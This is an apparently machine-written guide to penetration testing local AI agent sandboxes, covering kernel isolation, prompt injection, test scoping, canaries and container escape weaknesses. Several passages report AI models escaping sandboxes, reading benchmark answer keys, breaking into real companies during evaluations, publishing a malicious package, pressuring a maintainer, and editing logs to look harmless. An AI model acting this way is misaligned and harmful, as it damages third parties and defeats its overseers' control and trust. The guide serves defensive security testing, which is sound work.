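# Penetration testing of local AI agent sandboxes: escapes, resource exhaustion and tampered artefacts

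## What a local agent sandbox is and what a penetration test asks of it

A local AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out on the user's machine. Examples include the coding assistants Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, as well as OpenClaw, which also controls a browser and messaging applications. Local agents can run shell commands, edit files and install software, usually with all the rights of the person who started them. A sandbox is the set of technical limits on the files, processes, network connections and machine resources the agent can use. The host is the machine and user account outside those limits. An escape is any effect on the host that the sandbox's policy should have prevented, whether the agent causes it directly or through another program. A penetration test is an authorised attempt, within an agreed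 scope, to break a system's security and report how it failed.

### One bug fix, from the request to the host

Suppose a developer downloads a repository from the internet and asks an agent to fix a failing test. Between the request and the machine sits the agent runtime, the ordinary code around the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, list its parts: a prompt builder, a parser, a tool dispatcher, a skill loader, a memory writer, a network client and a permission gate. All of them run with the same privileges, so no part contains a fault in another. The task goes through them roughly like this:

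1. The developer opens the folder. Some agents read project settings at this moment, and a settings file can define a hook, which is a command that runs automatically when some event occurs. Whoever wrote the repository wrote that file, so untrusted material can arrive before anyone has typed a request.
2. The developer types the request, perhaps with setup instructions pasted from an email or a web page. The pasted text comes in with the user's own authority.
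3. The prompt builder joins the request to standing instructions and stored memory. Many repositories carry their own instruction files for agents, and strangers may have written those too.
4. The model replies with a proposed action, such as reading the failing test. The parser turns the reply into a tool call, the permission gate allows it, refuses it or asks the user, and the dispatcher carries it out. Nothing enters from outside here, but the reply deserves no more trust than the least trusted text in the prompt.
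5. The agent reads source files, comments, the git history and perhaps a pull request about the bug. Any of these can contain text from an attacker.
6. The test needs a missing library, so the agent installs a package, which may run scripts of its own during installation. A skill (a bundle of instructions, often with scripts, that extends what the agent can do) comes in the same way. So does a tool server, a program that offers tools to the agent, commonly over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and it goes on sending text back for as long as the agent uses it.
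7. The agent runs the test suite. This executes the repository's code, the package's code and whatever the model has just written.
8. The agent writes its fix into the workspace, the folder it may change. The test results go back to the prompt builder and the cycle repeats until the test passes. The developer's editor, git and other host programs then read the changed files, which gives hostile material a way out of the sandbox that breaks none of its limits.

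The permission gate in step 4 and a sandbox around step 7 are separate controls. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Asking often is weak protection. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Letting most commands run without a prompt inside an operating-system sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

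Products also differ in how much of the task the sandbox covers. As of June 2026, Codex by default turned off network access for local commands and confined their writes to the workspace. As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and then covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. A tester therefore learns very little from the claim that an agent is sandboxed until someone has checked which of the eight steps the limits cover.

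### What each kind of limit does

A program gets files, memory, network connections and almost everything else it needs through system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most sandboxes restrict what a program can get from the kernel.

Linux containers combine several such restrictions. A namespace makes processes appear to have their own copy of a shared system resource (Linux man-pages, *namespaces(7)*), so a container's processes can have their own process list or network without seeing the host's. Control groups cap or monitor how much memory, processor time and other resources each group of processes uses (Linux man-pages, *cgroups(7)*). Capabilities divide the superuser's privileges into separate units, so a process can hold one administrative right without the rest (Linux man-pages, *capabilities(7)*).

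A system-call filter, which on Linux means seccomp, checks the number and arguments of each call. The filter cannot follow pointers, and a file's path reaches the kernel as a pointer, so it can detect that a program is trying to open a file but not which one. According to the Linux kernel documentation, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." The documentation describes filtering as a way to reduce the exposed part of the kernel, which sandbox developers can combine with other measures.

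File-access rules close that gap. With Landlock, a Linux feature, a program lists the kinds of action to restrict and the folders and network ports it still needs, and the kernel denies those actions everywhere else. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that every child process inherits the restrictions and that nothing can lift them afterwards, though a process can add more. How much Landlock covers depends on the kernel. Rules for TCP connections arrived with version 4 of its interface, rules for UDP with version 10, and rules for capabilities and namespaces with version 12. Programs are advised to drop whatever the running kernel does not support and continue, so the same agent could be well confined on one laptop and free to open connections on another. This is a good reason to record the kernel version beside every test result.

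The corresponding system on macOS is Seatbelt, and Codex runs each command under a Seatbelt profile. On Linux, Codex uses seccomp together with bubblewrap, a tool that builds an isolated view of the filesystem. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why to enforce restrictions at the operating-system level. A check inside the agent can inspect the command the model proposes, but can't track what happens once that command starts another program. Seatbelt applies to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

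In all of these, the sandboxed program makes its system calls to the host's own kernel. gVisor's developers describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". They have an interest in saying this because they offer an alternative, but NVIDIA's security testers make the same point about Seatbelt, bubblewrap and containers.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program, written in the Go language, that intercepts each system call and answers it itself. When a sandboxed process asks for its own process number, gVisor looks it up in a private table and the host's kernel hears nothing of the request. For some requests it does need the host, and then it makes calls of its own from a short permitted list. To get out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which have no code in common. A virtual machine goes further, with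 a complete guest kernel inside a boundary that the processor enforces, and a program called a hypervisor handling every exit from it. gVisor's developers themselves call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, at a steep cost in resources. NVIDIA also ranks full virtualisation above gVisor.

| Limit | Does the sandboxed program use the host's kernel? | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Yes | Kernel flaws; host folders or sockets that the user passes in |
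| Control groups | Yes | Everything except quantity |
| Capabilities | Yes | Whatever an ordinary user account may do |
| System-call filter (seccomp) | Yes | Flaws in the permitted calls; the choice of file |
| Landlock, Seatbelt | Yes | Kernel flaws; with Landlock, actions the installed version cannot restrict |
| gVisor | Only indirectly, through gVisor's own kernel | Leaks through the processor's behaviour; anything the configuration grants |
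| Virtual machine | No | Mounted folders; flaws in the hypervisor |

A virtual machine isolates only the software that runs inside it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, at first ran entirely inside one, so a startup failure made the whole product unusable. The company therefore moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some of them had to reach databases and other host processes. Anthropic judges that moving the loop reduced security only slightly, since the virtual machine still controls the files and network that executed code can reach. That seems fair for executed code, but more software on the host now takes input from untrusted sources, and a tester would want to examine that software.

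### Three sources of danger

In a prompt injection attack, the model follows hostile text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. The user's request, file contents and tool results all reach the model as text, so a comment in a source file can be worded like an order from the user. NVIDIA calls prompt injection the primary threat to coding agents and says the hostile text can arrive in repositories, pull requests, git histories, instruction files and MCP replies.

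A user can also unknowingly give the agent a malicious instruction. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. Its routine-looking setup steps included an instruction to send the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Defences in the model had little to detect because the instruction came from the user, whose wishes the model should follow. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic are effective in such a case.

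Training has made ordinary injections much less likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure matters more to a tester because an attacker who can publish a repository can try many times.

Once hostile software is running, it can do harm however well the model reasons. A package's malicious installation script, for example, can read anything the sandbox lets it read. Anthropic argues that every outside resource carries the risk of both hostile software and hostile text, and that the usual precautions (fixing the version, verifying signatures and reviewing the source) address only the software. A connector to the code-hosting site GitHub may pass every malware check and still load a README file containing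 malicious instructions into the prompt. The operator of a remote tool can also change it after the user has approved it, whereas a local copy stays the same.

The remaining danger is that an agent may overstep while pursuing the task its user gave it, with no attacker involved. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a git history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were running on and decrypt its answer key. In the bug-fix example, an agent that cannot install the missing library by the permitted route may look for another. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a preprint survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which benign but out-of-scope actions occurred at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. That figure is the top of a range from a single paper and should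 not be treated as a general rate, but it is high enough to justify test cases with no hostile content. Such a test gives the agent an honest task, blocks the obvious route, and places a canary, which is a harmless marker, on the far side of the boundary. If the canary is read, changed or transmitted, something got across.

Anthropic divides the risks slightly differently, counting misuse by the user as a category and grouping hostile text and hostile software under external attackers. For testing, it helps to keep text and software separate, because a signature check that stops an altered package won't stop a comment from manipulating the agent.

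### Why the test starts with code already running

In many penetration tests, the goal is to get the target to run the tester's code. NVIDIA points out that coding agents already execute arbitrary code by design, because they have to run what they write to see whether it works. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes code execution inside the container and tests only whether the agent can get out.

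A tester of a local agent can likewise assume that hostile code is running inside the sandbox, however it got there, and find out what it can reach. The tester then doesn't have to find an injection that fools the current model, and the finding remains valid when the vendor updates the model. The underlying argument, from Rashidi, is that an attacker who has taken over the model gains nothing if the layer below refuses the action.

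Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest whose targets included Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor, set similar limits on what counted as a valid attack. According to Rashidi, an entry had to begin from a common use of the agent, such as work on a repository that the contestant controlled. The rules excluded manipulated model output that crossed no security boundary and any attack that needed an unsafe or permission-less mode. Contestants still demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products.

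Whether code execution counts as a finding depends on where it happens. A tester learns nothing when a test suite runs a command inside the sandbox. It is a serious flaw, however, if the repository's own code runs on the host before the user has agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-59536, before version 1.0.111. A CVE identifier is a public catalogue number for one disclosed vulnerability, which gives vendors, scanners and testers a common reference for it.

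### How a penetration test differs from a scan, an audit and a benchmark

A vulnerability scan compares installed software and settings with a list of known problems. It would flag a copy of runc, a program that starts containers, that still had CVE-2024-21626, a flaw that lets a crafted container reach the host's files. A scan is quick and easy to repeat, but it cannot find a flaw that nobody has catalogued, and it usually reveals little about how one user's agent, editor and tool servers behave together.

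A source-code audit examines a program's code, often without running it. ClawAudit, by Zhang and colleagues, searches agent runtimes for recurring faulty patterns, but it excludes general resource exhaustion because that appears only while the program is running. A capability benchmark measures what a model can do. SandboxEscapeBench, by Marchand and colleagues, plants known weaknesses in containers and records how often models exploit them. A model's score, high or low, does not show whether a particular laptop has any of those weaknesses.

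A penetration test examines one installation in operation, with its actual versions, settings, mounted folders and connected tools. Its coverage is limited because testers try only the attacks they think of, within the scope and time they have. A report with no findings is therefore evidence that the installation resists the attempts listed, but weaker evidence that it would resist others.

### The three questions

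A penetration test checks whether anything inside the sandbox can cross the boundary. Crossings include breaking directly through the kernel or hypervisor, reading a forbidden file, and connecting to a forbidden address. They also include the indirect case in which a host program acts on a file that the agent wrote.

A penetration test checks whether a task can exhaust the machine or the budget. A resource limit is an enforced ceiling on memory, processor time, processes, disk, tokens (the units of text by which model providers charge), tool calls or money. An agent that keeps retrying a failed repair will use up all of these resources even without an attacker. Control groups can cap memory and processor time, but the kernel does not track token costs, so the agent runtime or the model provider has to count them.

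The tester alters an artefact after its publisher has signed it and observes whether the agent's toolchain rejects it. An artefact is any file the toolchain loads, such as a package, container image, model file, skill or tool server. Digests and signatures help to detect the change. A digest is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. A signature is cryptographic evidence that the holder of a key approved a particular digest. A package that was malicious when its publisher signed it would pass the signature check, and the sandbox would then have to contain it.

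## Setting the scope and building a safe test environment

### Authority, scope and stop conditions

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so a penetration test begins with written permission from the owners of the systems being tested. A local agent usually uses systems that belong to different owners. The owner of a laptop can authorise attacks on the laptop, but not on the model provider's service, the public registry from which the agent installs packages, or a tool server that another company runs. The scope document should list each system as in scope, out of scope, or replaced by a copy for the test.

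The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists what security teams normally write down: the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials, the stop conditions, a duty to give notice if the tester encounters production data, and rules for keeping and destroying evidence. An agent also needs limits on the kinds of action it may take. A scope document that only lists a code-hosting site as permitted allows the agent to download a file, but also to open an account and send messages to strangers.

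Stop conditions state when someone must halt the test, such as after contact with an excluded system. In October 2026 three US agencies (the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The practices call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that have stopped working or been tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Monitor failure should be a stop condition because without a monitor nobody would know that the other conditions had been met. Whoever has the authority to stop the test needs a way to do it from outside the agent, and should try it before the first run.

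The agencies' definition of a "control incident" covers only uninstructed actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. That distinction helps testers decide what to repair, but it shouldn't affect the stop condition, since the harm to an out-of-scope system is the same either way.

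### What the tester starts with

The document also specifies the tester's starting access. In the bug-fix example from the previous section, a tester might control only the contents of the repository, a package the agent installs, or a process already running inside the sandbox. This choice affects how serious a finding is, because an attacker who wants to exploit a sandbox escape must first get code into the sandbox, but if a repository can run code on the host as soon as the user opens the folder, the attacker only has to publish it.

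Testers can work with or without the agent's source code. Without it, they rely on the program's behaviour, settings and documentation, roughly as an outside attacker would against a closed product. They can observe what the sandbox does under the conditions they try, but may miss the one that matters. Suppose an agent silently runs commands unsandboxed when a required component is missing. A tester could find this behaviour by reading the source, but without it would have to think of removing the component.

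Source code can mislead a tester because the installed version may differ from the published one, a setting may disable the faulty branch, or a check that looks sound may fail on a particular kernel. A suspected flaw in the code is therefore unconfirmed until the tester reproduces it on the running installation. When an agent's code is public, as OpenClaw's is, there is little reason to withhold it from the tester, since attackers already have it. For closed products, it is sensible to provide the source if the vendor agrees, and to mark which findings depended on it.

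### The inventory and the policy

The tester next lists everything the sandbox can read, write, call or reach. Each item needs a stated policy. If nobody has decided whether the agent may edit the project's git settings, a test that edits them gives no clear result. Where the vendor's documentation doesn't state a policy, the tester and the owner have to agree on one before testing starts.

Part of such an inventory for the bug-fix example might look like this:

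| Item | Policy | Outside evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Source files in the workspace | Read and write | None needed |
| Git and editor settings in the workspace | Read only | The file's digest changes |
| Credentials in the home folder | No access | A planted fake credential turns up elsewhere |
| Package registry | Download from a local copy | The network log shows any other registry |
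| Model provider's service | Connect through a gateway | The network log shows any other destination |
| Local tool servers | Call the listed tools only | The server's log shows another call |
| Service that manages containers | No access | A new container appears on the host |
| Memory, processes and spending | Up to a stated ceiling | An outside meter passes the ceiling |

Testers can use a published set of categories to find gaps in the inventory. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo et al., 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that work with a user's files and tools, defines nine ways for hostile material to enter: session memory, retrieved knowledge, command execution, files, the network, messages from other agents, work delegated to subagents, MCP services and skills. It also defines five harmful effects: disclosure of information, unauthorised access, tampering with data, destruction of a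 system and exhaustion of resources. For each of the 45 resulting pairs, a tester can check which items in the inventory would be involved. Many pairs will not apply to a given laptop, and the scope document can record that.

### A sandbox inside a stronger one

If a test succeeds, hostile code leaves the sandbox, so it needs to end up somewhere harmless. Testers usually build a virtual machine that imitates the user's computer and install the agent and its sandbox inside it. The virtual machine's operating system serves as the host. Because the tester relies on the virtual machine to contain any code that escapes the sandbox, its boundary must be stronger than the sandbox's.

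*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) derives the same requirement for benchmarks. If an agent has to find a subtle flaw in a well-vetted cryptographic library inside an ordinary container, breaking the container may be easier. A virtual machine is therefore a suitable outer layer when the sandbox under test is a container or a set of file rules. When the product's own sandbox is a virtual machine, a separate physical computer is safer, because one hypervisor flaw might defeat both layers. The outer layer is also a precaution against flaws the tester does not suspect, since models in SandboxEscapeBench found some escape routes that its designers had not planned.

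OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the same idea at a larger scale. The company trains its models in sandboxes that restrict their privileges. These sandboxes run inside virtual machines, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to escape. A tester with one laptop can apply the same principle by briefly attacking the outer layer before relying on it.

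The virtual machine should have no shared folders, shared clipboard or real credentials. It should otherwise match the user's computer closely, including the kernel version, the agent's settings and the location of credential files. Each run should start from a fresh copy, because a file left by one attack could help or block the next. Kuang and colleagues create a new container for every run and destroy it afterwards, even if the run fails.

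The network is harder to imitate because an agent that uses a hosted model has to reach the model provider, so the tester can't disconnect it completely. A gateway outside the virtual machine can allow traffic only to the provider and record every attempt to reach another destination, while local copies stand in for the package registry, the code host and any tool servers. If the model runs on the machine itself, the tester can disconnect the machine completely. In an open letter, 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask organisations to make disconnection the initial default when testing models capable of cyberattacks, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

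The argument against disconnecting the test environment is realism. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that real attackers use the internet, so scenarios without it are sometimes a poor guide to what a model could do. This matters somewhat when measuring a model's hacking ability, but much less when testing a sandbox on a laptop, because a connection to a forbidden address is a failure whether a real company or the tester's own recording server answers.

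### Test networks that were open to the internet

Several of Irregular's evaluations went wrong in 2026 because models had unintended internet access. The evaluations measured hacking ability rather than sandbox strength, but they needed the same preparation as a penetration test.

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 past runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where the model could look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding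 between Anthropic and Irregular.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one, and in four runs extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, a document in the scenario told new employees to install a Python package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

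A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) likewise blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access. That model exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. Gemini guessed a password at one company, which had the same name as the fictional target. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini's web searches also found credentials for other companies in public repositories. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that Google had made sure the three organisations knew and had worked with its partner on changes to the testing process. OpenAI also reported an unintended connection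 and a fictional name that matched a real domain.

These disclosures are not independent evidence of how common such failures are. Irregular says they all refer to one underlying issue that began in a single scenario. But Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios, which suggests the open connection affected more than one. Irregular's chief executive later said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Irregular says it has fixed the known problems, but one critic told The Record that outside readers could not verify any of its account.

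The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of failure in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and ran the models without the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and says that no agent broke out of its sandbox.

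AISI noticed only because general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and nobody had told them not to use it for anything else. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe no solution existed within the intended task.

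A network check before the first run would have caught Irregular's error. Someone could have tried to connect from the agent's own position to an outside server that the testers controlled, and the connection would have succeeded when it should have failed. The same check would not have exposed the fault at AISI, where the connection was intentional but the policy permitted far more than the task required.

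| What went wrong | What the scope document should have settled | What a check before the run should have shown |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt ruled out internet access, but the machine had it | Who configures isolation, and who confirms it | A connection to an outside test server succeeds |
| A fictional company had a real company's name | Which addresses belong to the exercise | The name leads to a real website |
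| A fictional package name was free on PyPI | That agents may not publish anything | The public registry is reachable |
| Agents at AISI used download access to approach real people | Permitted sites, and bans on accounts, messages and uploads | The gateway lets an upload through |
| A faulty prompt at AISI made the task look unsolvable | The intended solution | A person or script following the prompt gets stuck |

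These checks need repeating. Irregular points out that someone can register a fictional company's name as a domain after the designers have checked it, and it now plans to revalidate scenarios before each run. For websites inside the exercise, testers can use the domain endings that internet standards reserve for testing, which nobody can register. Every check also needs a control, such as a connection to a permitted server. If that connection fails too, the test tool may be broken, and the other failed connections are not evidence of isolation.

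Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. A clear prompt is easy to write and may prevent some accidents, but it can't replace the gateway. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its limits. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that the institute had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and was resuming most of its work after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs evaluations.

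### Canaries and outside records

A model's account of what it did is weak evidence about what happened. Early in one run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, so its log would have described a simulated success. At AISI, when people questioned an agent's code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A model in a sandbox test may also report an escape because it has gained administrator rights, when it has them only inside the container.

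Canaries give a more reliable answer. The tester puts a long random value in a file on the simulated host, where no permitted action can reach it. If the value appears in the agent's output, something has read the file, since nobody could guess the value. To detect changes, the tester records the digest of a second file and checks whether it still matches. A fake credential or an address on the tester's own server can show that data has been sent out. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend hidden, randomised values of this kind, and advise against trusting a score if the agent reproduces one. Each forbidden item in the inventory needs its own canary, with new values for every run so that an old value can't be mistaken for a new breach. The tester should also trigger each canary once by hand, because a broken canary looks the same in a report as one that nobody touched.

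EvoRiskBench verifies attacks more fully. Each test case specifies an ordinary user task, the hostile text, the machine's starting state and a verifier for one particular effect. The agent then works in a fresh Windows container, and the verifier examines the record of the agent's actions and the final state of files and other resources. Where those leave gaps, the verifier also examines process and network events from Event Tracing for Windows, a logging facility in the operating system. An attack counts as successful only if this evidence confirms the effect, so it is not enough for the agent to agree to do something harmful, or to try and fail.

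Kuang and colleagues ran 450 cases on each of nine combinations of a model and an agent program, and attacks succeeded in 37.46% of the 4,050 runs. The success rates were 58.81% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, 49.11% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.44% for Claude Opus 5. The average rates for the three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw) differed by only 5.41 percentage points. Despite its low overall rate, Opus 5 was vulnerable to attacks that entered through the network and aimed to destroy a system, which succeeded in 17 of 30 runs. A single overall rate is therefore a poor substitute for results on each item in the inventory.

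These figures measure prompt injection, not sandbox escape, and the benchmark's unattended runs skipped approval prompts and switched off Codex's own sandbox. When building the benchmark, the researchers tried each candidate attack three times and kept it only if it succeeded at least twice. This is a good way to exclude attacks that worked once by luck, but the success rates therefore describe attacks that were chosen because they worked.

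EvoRiskBench assumes that the attacker can't forge the evidence, which may not hold in an escape test. Code that has escaped onto the simulated host might be able to alter any log stored there, so the tester should send process and network records out of the virtual machine as they are made and, from outside the machine, compare its disk with the original. The agent's transcript is still worth keeping because it often explains how a breach happened, and Anthropic found its incidents by reading transcripts.

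### What a series of clean runs proves

Models vary from run to run, so an attack that fails once may succeed the next time. Suppose that each trial has the same probability p of an escape and that the trials are independent. The probability of no escapes in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean series would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

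p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 5 trials produces an escape, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the escape rate is about 45%. The bound falls to about 14% with 20 such trials, about 5% with 60 and about 1% with 300. For a large number of trials n, it is close to 3/n.

Even a 5% escape rate may be too high when an attacker can try repeatedly. At the upper bound for 60 clean trials, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of escaping at least once.

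Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Sixty runs would have less than a 1% chance of including such an incident, and it would take about 30,000 clean runs to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 10,000. Repeated trials are a poor way to find configuration errors that a direct check can find. A single connection attempt would have exposed the open network immediately.

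The trials also have to be independent. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and files it had left behind. Those runs influenced one another through the open internet, so the formula would not apply to them even if most had been clean. If a fixed attack script does the same thing each time, you learn little more from 60 runs than from one. Repetition is useful when something varies, such as the model's decisions or the timing of two processes.

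A bound also applies only to the model tested, and a model update can make it too high or too low. By AISI's figures, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, but at about nine runs each, the upper bound for any one of them is still around 28%. When Anthropic later tested two newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company called concerning.

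The result of a test also depends on the tester and the configuration. A more skilled tester, or one with the source code, makes different attempts, and a new kernel or one extra shared folder changes what those attempts can reach. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest stating the effort as a budget, for example by treating an environment as effectively secure if an agent told to cheat has not compromised it after $10,000 of computing. They acknowledge that this is no guarantee, but readers can at least see how much effort went into the test.

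Testers should therefore record the model, the agent and kernel versions, the settings, their starting access and the outcome of the network check with each result. SC Media's commentary raises the question of whether an evaluator who discovers a faulty configuration three months later could tell a customer if the customer's runs had used it. These records let the tester answer and repeat only the affected runs.

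## Testing containers, kernels and virtual machines for escapes

### The order of work

It is quicker to start by reviewing the configuration and comparing the versions in use with known vulnerabilities, and then to try a few of the suspected weaknesses against a canary. A tester who begins with kernel exploits may spend days attacking a sandbox that one wrong setting has already left open.

For the configuration review, the tester lists the sandboxed process's user account, capabilities and system-call filter, the host folders and sockets visible to it, and any namespaces it shares with the host. The tester should take this list from the running process, because a configuration file shows only the requested settings, and an agent may have dropped a restriction that the kernel does not support. Any difference from the agreed policy is a finding, though its severity is not yet known.

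The version comparison covers the kernel, the container runtime (the software that starts and manages containers), the hypervisor, and any component that shares files between a virtual machine and the host. A virtual machine also has a guest kernel, which may not be updated when the host is.

A kernel's version number is not a reliable sign of whether a machine is vulnerable. Linux distributions often add security fixes to older kernels, so a patched machine can look vulnerable. A machine that has downloaded a new kernel but not restarted still runs the old one. Other security controls sometimes block attacks on an unpatched kernel. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), for example, is a kernel flaw that lets an ordinary process in a container escape to the host. In May 2026 Docker announced that its engine could protect containers on unpatched kernels with seccomp and two Linux access-control systems,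 AppArmor and SELinux. A scan that checked only the kernel version would still flag a machine with this protection. Testers have to try the exploit on a copy of the machine to find out whether the protection works.

The canary is for cases like this, where the settings and versions leave real doubt, and for weaknesses with the worst consequences. Many findings don't need it. For example, if the kernel lacks a fix and nothing else blocks the flaw, the tester can recommend the update without running an exploit that might crash the machine.

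An escape test needs a control, as the network checks do. Marchand and colleagues keep a reference solution for every task in SandboxEscapeBench, their benchmark of container escapes, and run it to confirm that the planted weakness can be exploited. A penetration tester can deliberately weaken a copy of the sandbox and repeat the test there, and if the test still doesn't reach the canary, the test is faulty.

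### Five weaknesses and their repairs

| Weakness | What fails | Repair | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive privileges | An administrator inside the container can use the host's kernel with an administrator's rights | Remove privileged mode, unneeded capabilities and shared namespaces | The process holds only the agreed rights and cannot reach the canary with them |
| Exposed management interface | A host service carries out requests from inside the container | Keep its socket out of the sandbox, or run a separate service inside a virtual machine | Connections from inside fail, and no new container appears on the host |
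| Writable host folder | Nothing fails, because the sandbox grants the access | Share only the workspace, and enforce read-only access on the host's side | A canary outside the folder stays unread, and read-only files keep their digests |
| Runtime flaw | The program that builds the container leaves a way out | Update the runtime | The attempt reaches the canary on an old copy and fails on the current version |
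| Kernel flaw | The kernel stops enforcing the other limits | Update and restart; filter the affected calls until then | The attempt succeeds on an unprotected copy and fails on the real configuration |

A single capability is easier to underestimate than privileged mode, an easily spotted setting that removes most of a container's restrictions at once. In one SandboxEscapeBench task, a capability that lets a process skip permission checks when reading files is enough to read any file on the host.

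The management interface most often exposed is the Docker daemon's socket. The daemon is a background service that creates containers and normally has administrator rights on the host. A program that can send requests to the socket can request a new container with the host's disk attached, however tightly its own container is confined. Developers expose the socket so that agents can build or test containers. Pillar Security has used such a daemon to escape several coding agents' sandboxes.

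Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* summarises Docker's advice on choosing between ordinary containers and microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly. Docker recommends containers for lightweight packaging that doesn't need access to the host's Docker service, and microVMs for autonomous software that needs extensive Docker capabilities but can't be trusted with the host.

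A shared folder can expose more than the files in it. If it contains the host's scheduled jobs, for example, the host will later run whatever the agent writes there. The agent also has to write to its workspace to do its work, so a tester can pass the sandbox for keeping writes inside the workspace without checking what host programs later do with those files.

Runtime flaws are in the software that sets up the boundary. A 2019 flaw in runc let a malicious container replace runc on the host, so the next container to start would run the attacker's code as administrator. Desktop tools have similar flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker Desktop for macOS Inference Server Permissive Allow List Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes a sandbox for running models locally whose list of permitted inputs was too broad. Code already inside the sandbox could escape and run as the current user.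 Docker has released an update.

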